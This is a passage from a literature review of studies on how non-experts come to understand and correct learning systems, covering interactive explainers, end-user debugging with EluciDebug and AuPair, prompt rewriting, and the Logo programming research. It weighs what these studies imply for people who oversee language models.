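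In a follow-up analysis of the same experiment, Liu and colleagues looked at which features participants considered important. Those with the interactive version were more likely than those with the static version to name age and race, and less likely to name the features that carried the most weight in the model, even though the weights were on their screens. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce people's existing biases. The analysis was exploratory, and participants may have reported what they thought *should* predict reoffending rather than what the model used. Still, having more information and more control did not bring their answers closer to the model's actual weights.

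### A tool against a blog post and a video

Transformer Explainer, the tool that Lincroft and colleagues compared with PatchLens, did produce higher test scores than static material. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 90 people who knew little about generative AI but wanted to learn. For up to 45 minutes, thirty used the tool, thirty read a popular blog post and thirty watched a video series. All then took a closed-book, seven-question quiz on how language models work.

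Tool users got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than the blog or video groups (*p* = 0.021 in each case). Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. Doubling the *p*-values to allow for both directions gives about 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. They also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as studying too briefly or failing simple questions about their material. Those questions differed between the three groups. If one set was harder, it may have removed more of the weaker learners from that group.

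The tool differs from the blog and video in many ways besides giving users control. It has animated diagrams, a single layout that follows the data through the model, and a 20-page guide that highlights the relevant part of the screen at each step. Users rated the guide the most helpful feature. The designers had added it after testers of an earlier version found the tool hard to get started with. Cho and colleagues drew up a list of learning objectives with three instructors, two of whom were co-authors of the paper. The tool was bound to fit this list better than the blog and video, which other people had made and Cho and colleagues cut down to match it.

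Cho and colleagues argue that the results across topics favour interactivity. Tool users outscored blog readers most clearly on how a model picks its next word, where they could move a slider for "temperature", the setting that makes the choice more or less predictable. In one example, a low temperature gives the word "visualize" a 73% chance of coming next, and a higher one gives it 22%. Scores were lower on the purpose of the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and this was the only topic without its own interactive elements. This suggests that interactivity helps, but feed-forward layers may simply be harder to understand. Giving some users the same guide and animations with the temperature slider locked would help test whether interactivity made the difference.

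Tool users reported less mental demand than blog readers, unlike the students who used sliders in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment. Controls need not be mentally demanding if a guide explains which one to move and what to look for. However, the tool's controls do not change the network's internals, since even temperature is applied only after the last layer.

### Four tutorials in three formats

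Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, came closer to comparing two versions of the same lesson. They used four interactive articles from Google about diversity, fairness, language models and the assumptions built into datasets. The 605 participants either read an article in its interactive form, read a PDF with the same explanations but no simulations, or had no tutorial. Everyone answered two questions about a realistic case beforehand. Afterwards, they answered two about another case on the same topic, and more about the other three topics.

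Readers of the interactive articles improved on three topics. On fairness, for example, their average score rose from 0.47 on the first case to 0.77 on the second, where 1 is perfect. But people who had no fairness tutorial went from 0.39 to 0.75. They wouldn't have learned that much from answering two questions, so the second case must have been easier. This is probably because one question about the first case, a police system for locating gunshots, asked people to find the *false* statement, while the matching question about the second case asked which statements were true (see the appendix).

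Comparing the groups avoids this problem because everyone on a topic faced the same change in difficulty. After adjusting for initial scores, Zhao and colleagues found that interactive readers finished one percentage point above PDF readers and four points above people with no tutorial, but neither difference was significant. The study was large enough to make an advantage of more than about seven points over the PDF unlikely. However, scores barely differed between people with and without a tutorial, so the test is poorly suited to ranking the two tutorials.

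Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive articles helped people apply their knowledge to other topics. They argue this partly because interactive readers did about equally well on their own topic and the others, but that could also happen if the tutorial had taught them little about their own topic. A regression gives better evidence. Among people with equal scores on their own topic, interactive readers scored 14 points higher on the other topics than people with no tutorial. They also scored six points higher than PDF readers, but that difference was not significant, so the regression mainly supports giving people some kind of tutorial.

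### Why scores on language models fell

Average scores on the language-model topic fell in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities. That might explain why a tutorial failed to help, but it doesn't explain why people who read nothing also did worse the second time. Tiredness would affect everyone, but it should also have lowered scores on the other topics, and those scores mostly rose.

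The questions themselves are the most likely cause of the drop. According to the appendix, interactive readers first answered questions about a model that summarised scientific papers, and later about a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal brief. The other groups presumably had the same order. If the legal case was harder, scores would fall regardless of what people read in between. An easier second case would likewise explain the jump on fairness. Final scores fit this explanation, averaging 0.66 for interactive readers, 0.68 for PDF readers and 0.63 for people with no tutorial. They show no sign that either tutorial did harm. With about 50 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

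Giving half of each group the legal case first would have cancelled out any difference in difficulty, but several questions would still have required a judgement about good practice. In one, people had to select appropriate uses of a language model in legal work, with options that included generating ideas for arguments. A reader could learn a lot about how a model generates text and still disagree with the answer key. None of the language-model questions required people to predict a model's output.

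## Studies of end users debugging spreadsheets and learning systems

A teacher looking for the error behind a wrong total in a gradebook is doing what researchers call end-user debugging. So is someone trying to find out why their email program keeps putting messages in the wrong folder. Neither is trained in how such systems work. Experiments on end-user debugging are closer to the job of a non-specialist overseer than a quiz on language models is, because participants start with a system that is making mistakes and have to improve it. In one experiment, people changed a classifier's weights directly and then took a scored test of how it worked.

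### Tinkering with a spreadsheet

For *Tinkering and Gender in End-User Programmers' Debugging* (2006), Beckwith, Kissinger and colleagues gave 76 people two spreadsheets, each with five planted errors. Participants had used spreadsheets before but had little programming experience. They could mark any value as right or wrong, and the software coloured cells in response. For example, if someone put an X on a course average that looked wrong, the software shaded the cells most likely to have caused the error. Participants could also turn on arrows that showed which cells fed into which.

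The researchers counted an instance of tinkering whenever someone turned one of these features on and then turned it off as their next action. This definition leaves out a person who places an X, studies the shading and keeps the X, and it includes occasional accidental clicks. But researchers can apply it to a log of clicks without guessing at anyone's intentions.

Half the participants had a simple version of the software, in which one click placed a mark. The others had a version with longer explanations, help with finding test values, and tentative marks such as "seems right maybe", all of which took more clicks. Men tinkered an average of 27.3 times with the simple version and 10.1 times with the elaborate one, while women tinkered about equally with both (13.7 and 11.7 times).

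The men's extra tinkering with the simple version brought no measurable benefit. They fixed 5.9 of the ten errors with the simple version and 6.5 with the elaborate one, and scored 6.8 and 7.7 out of 12 on a test of what the X-marks did. Neither difference was statistically significant. The versions differed in more than the effort a click took, so the elaborate version's better explanations may have made up for the lost practice. Still, this is the part of the study with random assignment, and it gives no sign that more tinkering leads to more understanding.

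Among women, those who tinkered more understood the X-marks better and tested more of the spreadsheet, and people who tested more fixed more errors. Among men, tinkering did not predict understanding, and those who tinkered more between edits fixed fewer errors. Beckwith and colleagues traced part of this to repetition. One man, who turned a feature on and off in one cell and then immediately did it again, scored 5.5 on the test and fixed no errors. Repeats like this made up nearly 17% of men's tinkering in the simple version, almost twice the share in any other group, and the men who repeated most understood least. The software responds the same way every time, so a repeat adds no information. Existing confusion may also have led the men to repeat the same clicks.

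The women who used the elaborate version ended the session less confident in their debugging ability than they began it, and those who tinkered more between edits lost more confidence.

### Trying things and thinking about the result

Earlier classroom research had found that students think more critically about an answer when the teacher waits at least three seconds before continuing. Beckwith and colleagues therefore counted every pause of three seconds or more after an action. Women paused more often than men (220 times versus 190), and people of both sexes who paused more often fixed more errors and understood the X-marks better. The number of pauses accounted for 16% of the variation in understanding.

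Beckwith and colleagues interpret the pauses as time for reflection, and conclude that men's tinkering would have helped them if they had paused more. This is plausible, but the number of pauses also depends on how much people did. Everyone had the same 57 minutes, so someone who was stuck would have had a few long pauses, while someone who worked steadily would have had many short ones. Longer pauses did go with fewer errors fixed and worse understanding. The share of actions followed by a pause would have been a better measure of reflection, since it doesn't rise just because someone does more.

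Even so, the distinction matters for tools that alter a language model. One DimSteer user might drag "formality" back and forth until the draft sounds right. Another might move it once, notice that the draft also got longer, and try another prompt to see whether it happens again. The first user would score higher on a count of slider movements, but only the second has made an observation that could prove an idea wrong. To find out how much such tests contribute to understanding, researchers could give everyone the same slider and ask half of them to write down what they expect before each move.

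### A music recommender with and without a lesson

Kulesza and colleagues (2012) tested whether people come to understand a learning system just by using it. Their 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, spent five days with an internet radio service called AuPair. They started a station by naming an artist and then corrected it, such as by telling it to prefer "garage rock" or never to play songs from the 1980s. Everyone had learned to use these controls in a short tutorial, and about half had also learned how the software chose songs. They knew, for example, that AuPair compared artists by the words people used to describe them and gave distinctive words more weight than common ones. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

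For each of the six questions on the comprehension test, participants read a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. They also said how many of the options they could rule out. The researchers used this to measure confidence, which they multiplied into the score. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first day and the fifth. The result was nearly the same when the researchers left confidence out.

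Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using AuPair did not teach people what the fifteen-minute explanation had. People who did not get the explanation still became more confident in their account of how AuPair worked, from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25 on the last, when their confidence matched the other group's.

AuPair was hard to learn from because it never gave reasons for its choices and a song can suit a listener by luck. Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on systems such as gesture recognisers, where people did learn the most important points through repeated use. Someone using a gesture recogniser can see at once whether it got the gesture right.

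### Which way the causation runs

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that participants whose mental models improved most were the most likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The link was weak, however, with improvement accounting for 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found their corrections (*p* = 0.041) and 6% in their satisfaction with the playlists (*p* = 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

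A better mental model may have helped people make better corrections, or people whose stations responded well may have paid more attention and so learned more. Improvement is also hard to measure, because someone who guessed badly on the first day will tend to guess better on the fifth even without learning anything.

The randomly assigned lesson is a cleaner test of the first explanation, that understanding produced satisfaction. The lesson clearly raised understanding, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with their playlists, and people's final comprehension scores didn't predict satisfaction either. The study could have missed a modest benefit, since AuPair's small music library left some people without the songs they wanted whatever they did.

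The researchers also considered whether making corrections had improved people's mental models. They thought this unlikely because the number of interactions with the controls correlated with improvement only among people who had had the lesson (0.39, against 0.01 for the others). But the same pattern would be expected if people learn from tinkering once they know enough to interpret the results. With about 30 people in each group, a gap this large between the two correlations would arise by chance roughly one time in eight, so the data are inconclusive. The idea is worth testing because, if it is true, an explanation and a set of controls teach more together than either does alone.

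### How much an explanation should include

A year later, Kulesza and colleagues played recommended songs to 17 people and gave them explanations on paper that varied in soundness (how true they were) and completeness (how thorough they were). The soundest version showed several of the 100 decision trees that the software had used to judge a song. The least sound version replaced the trees with a single rule about one property, such as loudness.

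People given explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four best mental model scores. Those given sound but incomplete explanations scored among the worst, and seemed to spend most of their effort on the complicated sheet about individual songs. People stopped believing the one-rule explanations, and one participant could not understand why loudness kept coming up on the sheet. Each version had only four or five participants, so these results are suggestive at best.

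All 17 participants at some point thought the software used information it didn't have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though everyone had a sheet listing everything it used. Users of a language model have no such list to check. If people invent inputs for a recommender that uses a few properties, they will probably do so even more for a system that answers in fluent sentences.

### Correcting a classifier through its weights

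In explanatory debugging, a system explains its predictions and the user corrects it through the same explanation. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed the approach, and *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) set out its principles. Under these principles, explanations should be sound and as complete as possible without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to act on an explanation directly and undo their changes. The system should never ignore a correction and should show the effect of even a small one.

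They built these principles into EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which judges a message by how often its words have appeared in each folder. For each word and folder, the classifier computes

probability of the word = (*F* + *p*) / (sum of *F* + *p* over all words)

where *F* is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences. Normally *p* is 1, so that a word the folder has never contained doesn't get a probability of zero. EluciDebug displays each probability as a bar. When the user drags a bar upwards, the software raises *p*.

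Suppose the classifier uses only the words "goalie", "season" and "team". The hockey messages contain them 0, 1 and 6 times, and the baseball messages 0, 3 and 4 times. A new message reads "Goalie out for the season". The folders are the same size, so the classifier multiplies the probabilities of "goalie" and "season" in each folder. It gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for hockey and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for baseball, and files the message under baseball with 67% confidence. The user can see from the word cloud beside the message that "season" led to this choice and "goalie" had no effect. The user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" upwards, which adds 10 imaginary occurrences.

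| Word | Hockey, before | Hockey, after | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| goalie | 1/10 = 0.10 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.10 |
| season | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.40 |
| team | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/20 = 0.35 | 0.50 |

Hockey now gets 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 against 0.04, so the message moves to the hockey folder with 58% confidence.

Raising the probability of "goalie" also lowers the probabilities of the other two words, because the probabilities in a folder must add up to 1. The chance that a message containing only "team" is about hockey falls from 58% to 41%. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only three words. Anyone who knew the formula could have predicted this effect, and the user would have a good chance of noticing it, since EluciDebug puts a grey background behind every message whose predicted folder has just changed.

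### What the people who changed weights learned

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Each had 30 minutes to make the software as accurate as possible at separating hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from five examples of each. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or bars, which they could correct only by putting messages in the right folder.

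Afterwards, participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that these were the only information the software had. They then predicted how it would classify 12 new messages and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations, not the predictions, which participants could have guessed. The test was demanding because participants had to apply what they knew to topics they had not worked on.

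| Average score for correct reasons | EluciDebug | No explanations or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious words, out of 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle words, out of 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Folder size, out of 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

About three-quarters of the advantage comes from subtle words, which have no natural connection with a topic but happen to occur in its training messages. EluciDebug users understood that the classifier relies on the words in its training messages, whatever they mean, while the other group tended to assume that it would rely on the words a person would use.

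During the test, however, the EluciDebug group also got a sheet showing the weights of the important words, similar to the display they had worked with. The other group could have found the same words in the three training messages, but only if they knew to look. So the score partly measures whether people could read the display, as in the studies of trait charts.

The results for folder size support this suspicion. The classifier expects more messages in the folder that already has more, and EluciDebug showed this in a bar graph beside every prediction throughout the session. Most people in both groups still failed every question about it. They couldn't adjust this graph, and the sheet handed out for the test covered words, not folder size. People may have learned best the part of the system they could adjust, or they may have done best where they had notes. A third group that saw all the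 explanations but couldn't change anything, tested without the sheet, would help distinguish these possibilities. It would also show whether the benefit came from changing the weights or from seeing them, since the comparison group could do neither.

EluciDebug users also ended up with better classifiers, but only when the software restricted the comparison group's classifiers to ten words. The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and seldom includes others. With the restriction, EluciDebug users averaged 0.85 and the comparison group 0.77, although EluciDebug users had labelled only 47 messages each and the others 182. When the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the comparison group averaged 0.94 and EluciDebug users 0.87. The comparison group understood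 their classifiers much less, but trained better ones by labelling more examples. An overseer's success at improving a system is therefore poor evidence of how well they understand it.

### Why a word's weight is readable

Someone who sees "goalie: 0.55" in the hockey column knows what the number refers to, when it will matter and which way it will shift the prediction. The classifier also ignores how words combine, which is why it is called naive. "Goalie" counts the same whatever else the message contains, so a person can learn about one weight at a time.

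A language model uses each weight for every token of every text, so no weight belongs to a particular word. The weight multiplies one number in an activation. What that number represents depends on the layers before it, and the effect of the result depends on the layers after it, so the same weight may make a word more likely in one sentence and less likely in another. A user could look at any of the 70 billion weights in Llama-3.1-70B and learn nothing from it. Steering sliders have readable labels, but those are guesses, whereas "goalie" names exactly what the classifier responds to.

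Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because they could explain it honestly to a beginner. They point out that describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree explains a different model. They also limited EluciDebug to ten words at first. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) had tested the same kind of classifier in *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification* and found that people struggled to decide which of many words to adjust. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) surveyed later systems, many of them built for neural networks, in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* and found no general method that satisfies all the principles.

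The principles about correction carry over to language models better than the ones about explanation. DimSteer users can already undo a change and see which words it altered, but when they drag "formality" they see the effect on only one draft. In EluciDebug, a person who drags the bar for "goalie" sees the effect on more than a thousand messages.

### Readable weights without visible results

A later experiment suggests that readable weights are not enough if users can't see what their changes do. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues showed 388 people the decisions of a model that approved or rejected loans, and the weight it gave each of an applicant's attributes. More than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics. Participants could suggest new weights, but the researchers calculated the effects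 only after the study.

The model approved foreign applicants 0.718 times as often as citizens, and a common legal rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as discrimination. When Nakao and colleagues averaged everyone's suggestions for each application, the ratio rose to 0.814. But when they applied each person's average weights separately, 115 people's weights improved the ratio and 115 people's worsened it, as random changes might. The two groups differed significantly in the weight they gave to some attributes, including credit risk and the type of loan, but not in the weight they gave to nationality.

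This shows how little a person can tell from a weight's label about what changing it will do. Someone who wants foreigners to be treated more fairly will naturally look at "nationality" and may not suspect that the weight on credit risk matters more. The result is not a test of understanding, because nobody had asked participants to raise that particular ratio, and many were judging fairness by whether applicants could afford the loan.

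### Debugging by rewriting prompts

Most people who try to correct a language model today do it by rewriting the prompt. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) studied how people without AI expertise do this. Participants had a chatbot-design tool that let them test their prompts systematically, but they explored opportunistically and tended to generalise too far from what they saw. For example, a person might add "be concise", get a short reply and conclude that the instruction works. The reply might have been short anyway, and the instruction might fail in the next conversation. People who draw a general conclusion from a single patch to a model's internals make the same mistake.

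According to the literature review in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), prompting remains fragile even for sophisticated users. Without a standard to compare the output with, people revise blindly and lose track of what worked. One remedy it lists is regression testing for conversations, which means rerunning old conversations after changing a prompt to check that nothing else has broken. This gives prompt writers something like EluciDebug's grey backgrounds.

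Help from a chatbot does not necessarily teach novices how to debug. In *Who's the Leader?* (2025), novices used ChatGPT to debug machine-learning code, and all of them believed they had learned something. Interviews showed that they had mostly learned details, such as the settings of a particular type of model, rather than developed a mental model of how to debug a model.

*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026) classifies the strategies 174 students used after a model failed to write correct code from their first description of one problem. Most often they clarified what they wanted or added detail. One student submitted the same prompt again and reported learning from how much the code varied between attempts. It varied because a language model picks its words partly at random. Such repetition was useless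 in Beckwith and colleagues' spreadsheets, where the software always gave the same response.

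## Classroom evidence on learning by building and exploring

In *Mindstorms* (1980), Seymour Papert predicted that children would learn mathematics from programming almost as naturally as they learn to talk, and would carry ways of thinking from it into the rest of their lives. Some schools hoped for these results when they let children experiment freely with Logo, a programming language for children. When researchers tested the second prediction, pupils who had spent a year with Logo planned no better than pupils who hadn't. Other researchers later got children to apply debugging skills outside programming, but by teaching those skills directly.

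### What the turtle was meant to teach

The Logo turtle is a small wheeled robot or a triangle on a screen. The command FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps in the direction it faces, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees to the right on the spot. Running this pair of commands four times draws a square. An equilateral triangle needs turns of 120 degrees, which may surprise a child who knows that its corners measure 60. If the child uses turns of 60 degrees instead, the three sides form half a hexagon. The child can see that the drawing is wrong, and can find out why by following the turtle's path and noticing that it turns through the outside angle at each corner.

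Papert encouraged children to solve such problems by "playing Turtle". A child who wants to draw a circle walks in one and notices that this means taking a small step, turning a little and doing the same again. In Logo this becomes

REPEAT [FORWARD 1 RIGHT 1]

Papert calls this way of learning "body syntonic" because the child understands the circle through what they know about moving their own body. He also calls it "ego syntonic" because the child wants to draw the circle. He describes the turtle's world as a microworld, a small environment designed so that certain ideas develop easily in it, and compares it to an incubator. Children need angles and repetition to draw anything interesting, so they use these ideas as tools before studying them as school subjects.

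A girl called Pamela wrote one program to draw a square and another to draw a triangle, then ran them in turn to draw a house. The triangle appeared inside the square. She walked the turtle's path, saw that the triangle began with a right turn, and changed it to a left turn. Papert contrasts this with mathematics lessons, where children try to forget a wrong answer as fast as possible. Pamela had a reason to study her mistake because she wanted to draw the house.

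Seymour Papert thought personal interest was essential. As a small boy he had loved gears, and he later understood equations with two unknowns by picturing them as gears turning together. He wrote that giving every child a set of gears would miss the point, because other children might not fall in love with them. A computer can become many different things, so more children might find something on it that they care about.

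### Building a system and adjusting one

In Papert's plans for teaching physics, children do more than move things on a screen. They start with the ordinary turtle, whose commands change its position or heading. Next they use a turtle that accepts only commands that set its velocity, and then one that accepts only commands that *change* its velocity, which behaves like an object of fixed mass in Newton's physics. They also invent their own laws of motion and make turtles that follow them. Papert says this learning is not active "simply in the sense of interactive". Someone who has worked with several laws, including some they made up, knows what kind of thing a law of motion is.

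His evidence for this was a puzzle about a monkey and a rock of equal weight, hanging from opposite ends of a rope over a pulley. When the monkey climbs, the rock rises at the same speed. Papert gave the puzzle to several hundred MIT students who had passed demanding physics courses. More than three-quarters of those who had not seen it before answered wrongly or could not decide how to begin. He argues that experience with linked turtles would have helped them recognise the problem. It might have helped, but the students' failures show only that a physics course wasn't enough.

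Constructionism is Papert's name for the view that people learn especially well by building things they can share and inspect. A constructionist text from MIT describes children who wrote software to teach fractions, and argues that this goes far beyond handling ready-made rods or blocks. Someone writing a lesson on fractions has to decide what a fraction is and which examples would mislead a beginner, while someone handling the blocks can leave those decisions to their designer.

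By this standard, a DimSteer user is adjusting a system rather than building one, because the network and the sliders come ready-made. The user has a project, which is to improve a message, but can finish it without deciding anything about how the network works. PatchLens users are closer to experimenters because they choose their own prompts and which activations to replace, though they can't redesign the network either.

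Learners can build a toy network themselves. A teacher could give them the earlier example, in which a politeness slider also made the text longer, and ask them to choose weights so that the slider does not affect length. They would have to discover that the length readout must give a weight of zero to the number that the slider changes, and they would then know why the original slider had a side effect. Engineers choose a large language model's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets the weights, so even people who have built a model may not know how it produces a particular answer. Pamela, by contrast, could trace her mistake to a command because she had written every command herself.

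### A year of Logo and a list of chores

Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested whether programming makes children better planners. This was a reasonable test of Papert's claims, because his book lists planning among the general ideas that turtle projects teach. The 32 children in the first experiment attended a private school in Manhattan, and half were aged 8 or 9 and half 11 or 12. In each age group, eight children were learning Logo and eight were not. The Logo teachers followed Papert's approach, giving some simple instruction at the start but mostly answering questions while pupils worked on their own projects. Children in the Logo classes programmed for about 30 hours on average over the school year.

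Each child looked at a map of a classroom and tried to plan the shortest route for doing six chores, which included washing the tables, watering the plants and pushing in the chairs. Doing the chores one at a time meant crossing the room many times, so a better plan combined them. For example, a child could wash a table and push in its chairs on the same visit, and collect the sponge and the watering can together. The shortest possible route scored 100, and a route 20% longer scored 80. Pea and Kurland adjusted the scores of children who forgot a chore, so an average could exceed 100.

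| Average score for the last plan | First session | Four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Younger children, Logo | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| Younger children, no Logo | 46.8 | 67.4 |
| Older children, Logo | 96.2 | 107.3 |
| Older children, no Logo | 80.5 | 100.0 |

Pea and Kurland found no statistically significant difference between children who programmed in Logo and children who didn't, whether in their scores, in how they reorganised the chores, or in the kinds of decisions they voiced while planning. But the Logo groups scored higher in every comparison, and with eight children per group the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. For the younger children in the second session, the published figures give a 95% interval from about 5 points worse with Logo to more than 40 points better.

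The higher scores are not good evidence for Logo either. Pea and Kurland picked children whose teachers considered them reflective and talkative, but they also required the Logo pupils to have already spent a lot of time on Logo. Children who choose to spend more time programming may plan better to begin with. The Logo groups were already ahead in the first session, and they improved less afterwards. The younger programmers gained 16 points and the younger non-programmers 21, while the older programmers gained 11 and the older non-programmers 20. The Logo pupils had been programming for a while before the first session, so they may have benefited early on, but nothing suggests that the following four months helped them further.

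The second experiment, a year later, is more informative. The teachers gave more lessons, and Pea and Kurland chose pupils at random from each classroom, though they still couldn't assign children to Logo at random. They also made the task more like programming. Children planned the chores by giving a robot commands such as "walk to the shelf" and "pick up the sponge", and the software rejected impossible commands and explained why. Each child made three plans. Half could watch the robot's route on a screen after each plan and consult a printout of it, and the rest learned only how long the plan would take.

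The best possible plan took the robot 900 seconds. On their third attempt, the 32 Logo pupils produced plans that averaged about 1,162 seconds, against 1,135 for the 32 other pupils. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 46 seconds in favour of the Logo pupils to 101 seconds against them. Both groups together cut about 120 seconds from their plans between the first and third attempts, so a year of Logo is unlikely to have helped half as much as two more attempts at the task.

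Pea and Kurland had also predicted that programmers would consult their lists of commands more often, spend more time thinking at the start, and improve an existing plan rather than start over. The Logo pupils did none of these things more than the others. Hardly anyone used the lists. On average, children in every group asked to see their plan less than once per attempt, even though an on-screen message always reminded them that they could.

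### Learning to program without learning how programs work

The children may have had little planning skill to transfer. Pea and Kurland point out that people often write Logo programs with little or no planning. A child can type a command, look at the drawing and decide what to do next, much as DimSteer users do with a slider. This gives the child no practice in planning several steps ahead.

Many pupils hadn't learned much about Logo either. *Debate Grows on LOGO's Effect on Thinking Skills*, a 1983 Education Week article reprinted by Daily Papert, reports that children in another part of the research averaged 34 out of 100 on a Logo test. Few of the best programmers could explain instructions they had used. Their functional mental models let them produce drawings, but they had not learned how the commands in their programs worked.

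Kurland and Pea (1983), in *Children's Mental Models of Recursive Logo Programs*, asked children with a year of experience to think aloud about recursive programs and predict what the turtle would draw before they saw it. A recursive program contains an instruction to run itself again. Suppose a program moves the turtle forward, runs itself with a shorter distance until the distance is very small, and then turns the turtle right. Every unfinished copy of the program resumes when the copy inside it ends, so the turtle turns once for each copy. It is natural to misread the instruction in the middle as a jump back to the beginning, which would make the turtle turn only once, at the end. Many of the children read it this way, and continued to do so even when the turtle drew something they had not predicted.

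This parallels the use of model internals more closely than the chore task does. The children could read every instruction in a simple, fully predictable system and could see when a prediction failed, but they still did not replace the wrong idea. Someone who gets an unexpected result from a steering slider has less to go on, because the result may come from the direction, the prompt or the random choice of words.

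More experience did not reliably solve the problem. *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills* (Kurland, Pea and colleagues, 1986) followed high-school students who had studied programming for two years. Many still had only a rudimentary understanding of it, and the researchers again found no transfer to other kinds of thinking.

### The objection to the tests

Papert had expected tests like these to disappoint. He writes that a psychologist who tested him at age two, before and after he discovered gears, would have found nothing, because the important effects came many years later. He also believed the experience was valuable partly because he loved the gears, which another child might not. On this view, a task about sponges and chairs, given after a few months of Logo, could miss the most important effects.

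The objection somewhat weakens Pea and Kurland's first conclusion. A child could learn a lot about angles from the turtle without getting better at planning chores, and the experiments did not test geometry. But the objection also makes Papert's larger claim very hard to check, because almost any result is compatible with benefits that may take decades to appear and differ for each child. Papert's memory of the gears can't settle the matter either, since a boy who enjoyed working out how gears turn might have become a mathematician without them.

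The purpose of the learning also matters. A school might accept a benefit that arrives in adulthood, but someone who studies a language model in order to supervise it needs to be able to predict and diagnose its behaviour soon afterwards. Short-term tests can measure that ability.

Pea and Kurland found it plausible that programming *can* improve thinking if teachers use it to teach thinking skills. They distinguished this from the claim that it *will* do so while children explore on their own. They offered three explanations for their results: limitations of Logo, too little time, and too little teaching. Their experiments could not separate these, but they considered too little teaching the most likely, and complained that Papert told teachers not to teach but didn't tell them what to do instead. The extra lessons in their second experiment are consistent with this explanation, because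 they covered programming concepts and techniques, and a pupil can learn how to write a procedure without learning how to compare two plans.

### Teaching the skill that is supposed to transfer

David Klahr and Sharon Carver set out to teach a narrower skill, debugging. In two pilot studies, they confirmed that pupils in two Logo courses had not learned to debug effectively by discovery. They then worked out what a person has to know and do to find a bug, and designed lessons on each part. In two further studies, pupils who had these lessons learned to debug their programs and could also find errors in tasks unrelated to programming.

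Pamela's house shows why the parts of debugging need teaching. She compared the drawing she wanted with the one she got, guessed which part of the program caused the difference, checked her guess by walking the path, and changed only that part. Another child might have deleted everything and started again, or changed numbers until something looked like a roof, and still ended up with a house but no method to use on the next problem.

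De Corte, Verschaffei and Schrooten (1992) found the same pattern across the Logo research they reviewed in *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*. Early studies had disappointing results, while later ones tended to report that children acquired and transferred thinking skills. The reviewers give much of the credit to the teaching that accompanied the programming. Because the later studies kept Logo but changed the teaching, they are evidence that Logo itself was not the obstacle. They are weaker evidence that programming was necessary, since pupils might have learned as much from good debugging lessons that used other material.

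The most useful skill for someone with a panel of sliders is probably the control of variables, which means changing one thing at a time so that any difference in the result has only one possible cause. A DimSteer user who raises "formality" and "directness" together and gets a shorter draft can't tell which slider shortened it. Lorch (2010) summarises earlier research in which teaching this strategy to elementary and middle-school pupils produced rapid and lasting gains, which generally carried over to new tasks. Most of that research involved teaching children individually, so Lorch tested whether one of the teaching methods would also work with whole classes.

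People don't necessarily discover such strategies just because a tool allows them. In the experiment by Kölmel and colleagues, students with full control of their sliders could have run a nearly decisive test, but they learned no more than students whose sliders were fixed. A short lesson on what makes an experiment informative might have helped them more than control of the sliders did.

Psychologists have argued for years about how much guidance learners need. In 2004 Richard Mayer cited the Logo studies as part of decades of evidence that guided discovery works better than pure discovery. In 2006 Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that beginners learn less when they have to search for solutions with little help, because the search takes up the working memory they need for learning. Critics replied that the methods the three had attacked, such as problem-based learning,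 usually include a lot of help. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as guidance, and neither side of that exchange recommended having beginners explore without help.

Even Papert's examples include some guidance. An instructor suggested that the child who wanted to draw a circle try walking in one, which gave the child a way to look for the answer without revealing it. PatchLens's guided tasks similarly give users a prompt that works and then suggest that they write their own. To find out whether such help is necessary, a designer could give everyone the same controls, teach half of them to change one thing at a time, and test both groups on interventions they had not tried. Laboratory psychologists have studied the related question of whether people learn more when they try to understand a system or when they try to reach a goal with it.

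### Training a small language model

The closest classroom equivalent of building a language model is training a small one. Students in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* used the Little Language Machine, which runs in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. They chose texts, such as Shakespeare's works or children's stories, picked a model size (one option has 4 million parameters), and started the training. The model produced random characters at first and more coherent text within minutes. Students could stop at any point to try a prompt.

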